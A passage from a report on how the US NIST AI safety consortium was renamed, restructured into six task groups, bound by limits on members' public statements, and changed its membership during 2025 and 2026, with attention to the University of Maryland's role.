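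Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement that called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both descriptions are partly right, because CAISI kept testing for dangerous capabilities, but none of the tasks in Lutnick's announcement concerns fairness or gives the public a say in how developers build AI.

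The announcement did not mention the consortium either. NIST had originally described the consortium as a core element of the institute, but a NIST fact sheet from that month, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), listed CAISI and "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members" as separate activities.

In July 2025, the White House gave the consortium a new assignment in its AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations. The plan called for convening the "NIST AI Consortium" to develop a measurement science for testing AI, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that belongs to the consortium. NIST was using the new name on the consortium's web page by March 2026 and formally adopted it ten months after the plan came out.

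Brookings reports that the plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. In 2024, consortium members had worked on a reporting template for the framework's generative AI profile.

### The renaming of May 2026

On May 29, 2026, NIST formally renamed AISIC the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST said the new name reflected broader goals. The consortium would continue some of its previous work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI systems. NIST cited the Action Plan, Trump's 2025 order and a 2020 law on AI research as its grounds.

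Journalists focused on the missing word "safety". FedScoop called the new scope part of a "trend away from safety", and The National linked the change to the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which had promised to repeal Biden's executive order.

The official wording largely supports them. In the 2023 notice, NIST wanted its new measurement science to "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the successor notice, NIST (2026) repeated most of the sentence but dropped "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", so that it ended with "promote the development and use of AI".

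The methods may change less than the purpose. A test of whether a chatbot leaks private information works the same way whether the aim is to protect the public or to help companies adopt the chatbot. However, the purpose influences which tests researchers develop first.

### The six task groups

NIST replaced the five working groups of 2024 with six task groups:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft group works on ways to determine whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. A zero draft is an early but thorough draft of a standard, which NIST submits to the private-sector process for writing standards.
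- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group helps build a tool kit for NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program, which ran the chatbot pilot with television endings and travel directions. Annotators typically read a system's output and label what is wrong with it.
- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI and decides which matter most.
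- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, or BENGAL, works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. Its subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
- The AI Documentation Cards group prepares standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
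- The Chemical and Biological Security group restarts one of AISIC's groups, and its members share methods for evaluating AI in those fields.

NIST does not name the members of each group, so any match between a group and a Maryland institute is inferred from the institute's expertise. BENGAL is the clearest match for ARLIS, which already works for intelligence agencies that could use the results. The zero-draft group also suits ARLIS because ARLIS has experience in AI assurance.

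TRAILS would fit best in the annotation group. People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so someone has to decide whose judgment the labels should record and check how consistent the labels are. TRAILS studies participation and uses psychometrics, both of which would help. It would also fit the evaluation methods group, which wants input from people in a range of roles. TRAILS's governance research could contribute to documentation cards, but so could many other members' research. Neither institute's announcement suggests a fit with the chemical and biological group.

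Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have groups of their own, though BENGAL covers some attacks on models. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the Federal Register notice, lists other subjects the consortium may cover, including authenticating digital content, health care, forensic science, agriculture and the monitoring of AI systems after release. NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members, so there could be more groups than the six it has announced.

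PolicyRisk reports that if NIST sets up national-security research groups, NIST alone will decide which eligible members take part, and those members will have to meet additional security requirements. NIST planned to settle the requirements for classified work after the launch. It is unclear whether BENGAL comes under the national-security rules, since NIST lists it with the ordinary task groups. ARLIS probably has more experience with security requirements than most university institutes, but that would not entitle it to a place in the national-security groups.

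The government also does some of this testing without the consortium. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce formed in November 2024 to test AI models for national-security risks. Its members come from federal agencies, including the Defense Department, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were participating.

In July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. That wording suggests a lull, although NIST had described the research as "ongoing" in its May notice. There has been little public sign of the task groups since August. NIST updated the consortium's member list and application page on October 20, so it was still running the consortium, but neither page mentions a task-group meeting or result.

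### The amendment and the limits on public statements

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST expected them to accept the new terms. In its press release, NIST said they "must sign an amendment" to their agreements, while in the formal notice it said only that they "may be asked" to. By late July, it had sent drafts of the amendment to all original members with active CRADAs. PolicyRisk describes joining as free, so NIST may have dropped the annual fee that VentureBeat reported, if it ever charged one.

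NIST requires a completed amendment naming any new Maryland team member before that person can take part, even by attending a meeting. Whoever signs for the university must have the authority to bind it legally, which a lead researcher often lacks.

The amendment also limits what members can say publicly about the consortium. NIST's July 2026 FAQ gives the only statement they may use, in which the member says it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for AI. The statement also includes the disclaimer about commercial products and refers to the two Federal Register notices. NIST says that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if members go further. Members may repost NIST's own announcements. Anyone planning an op-ed or another outside article must send NIST a draft, which the consortium's staff and NIST's public affairs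 office will review and clear.

NIST has a good reason for some control, since a company could use its membership to suggest that the agency had approved its products, but the disclaimer already addresses this. The prescribed text does not allow for a researcher's name, a task group or a finding, even when a member has nothing to sell. Under these rules, Maryland would have needed clearance for its 2024 announcements.

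As a result, outsiders can now learn very little from Maryland's silence. Before the amendment, it could have meant that the university had little to report. Under the new rules, a university would publish the same statement whether it led a task group or never attended a meeting. NIST does not explain in its FAQ how the limits apply to scientific papers, and researchers could publish a paper on testing AI without mentioning the consortium. The best chance of learning more may be a NIST publication that names its contributors, such as a zero draft or a set of documentation templates.

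These limits fit poorly with NIST's earlier promise of openness. In March 2026, the consortium's web page still described its work as "open and transparent" and as a hub for interested parties. The application page, updated in October, mentions the hub but does not mention openness.

### The member lists of 2024 and 2026

NIST's February 2024 list of founding members has 225 entries, including one duplicate. The version updated on October 20, 2026, has 190. Duquesne University, the University at Albany and the University at Buffalo each appear twice, so it covers about 187 organizations. That is about a third fewer than the "more than 280" NIST cited in May.

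The University of Maryland, College Park, is still on the list, and its entry still covers the whole campus. This suggests that Maryland has signed the amendment, although NIST does not say that every listed organization has done so. TRAILS now has its own entry through George Washington University, which was not a founding member, so researchers there can take part under an agreement separate from Maryland's. Cornell is still listed, but Morgan State is on neither list. ARLIS does not have its own entry.

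The George Washington entry may not be recent. NIST admitted dozens of organizations in the months after the launch, and the list does not show when each joined. MeriTalk reported that NIST would begin reviewing new applicants in June 2026 and would probably do so twice a year after that, so some of the new names could come from the June review.

Princeton, Stanford, New York University, Pittsburgh and Southern California were founding members but are missing from the 2026 list. NIST does not explain why, and nothing in the list shows that they refused the new terms or left in protest. Their agreements may have expired, or their amendments may still have needed a signature or a correction. The figure of 280 may also include every organization that had ever joined. The omissions could also be mistakes, since one entry combines Kaiser's health plan with the accounting firm KPMG, which had separate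 entries in 2024.

The other changes do not follow a clear political pattern. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Data & Society Research Institute are no longer members, nor are Accenture, Bank of America and the AI company Hugging Face. Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance are still members, and Black in AI is on the list for the first time. Several large universities are new since 2024, including Berkeley, Pennsylvania, Virginia and Texas at Austin.

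### "Super intelligence" on the application page

By October 2026, NIST was inviting organizations with expertise in fields such as "Super Intelligence Metrology" to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". The consortium's subject was still artificial intelligence, but on September 29 Trump had ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence" on their websites and in other official documents. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

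Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, so an ordinary product recommender would count. In the AI industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, means AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A reader who knows only that meaning could easily conclude from NIST's page that Maryland had joined an effort to build such a system.

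Giella found both terms on the websites of other agencies, including the State and Energy departments. NIST also mixes them. It still calls the group the NIST AI Consortium, and its application form includes a question about the "AI expertise" an organization would bring.
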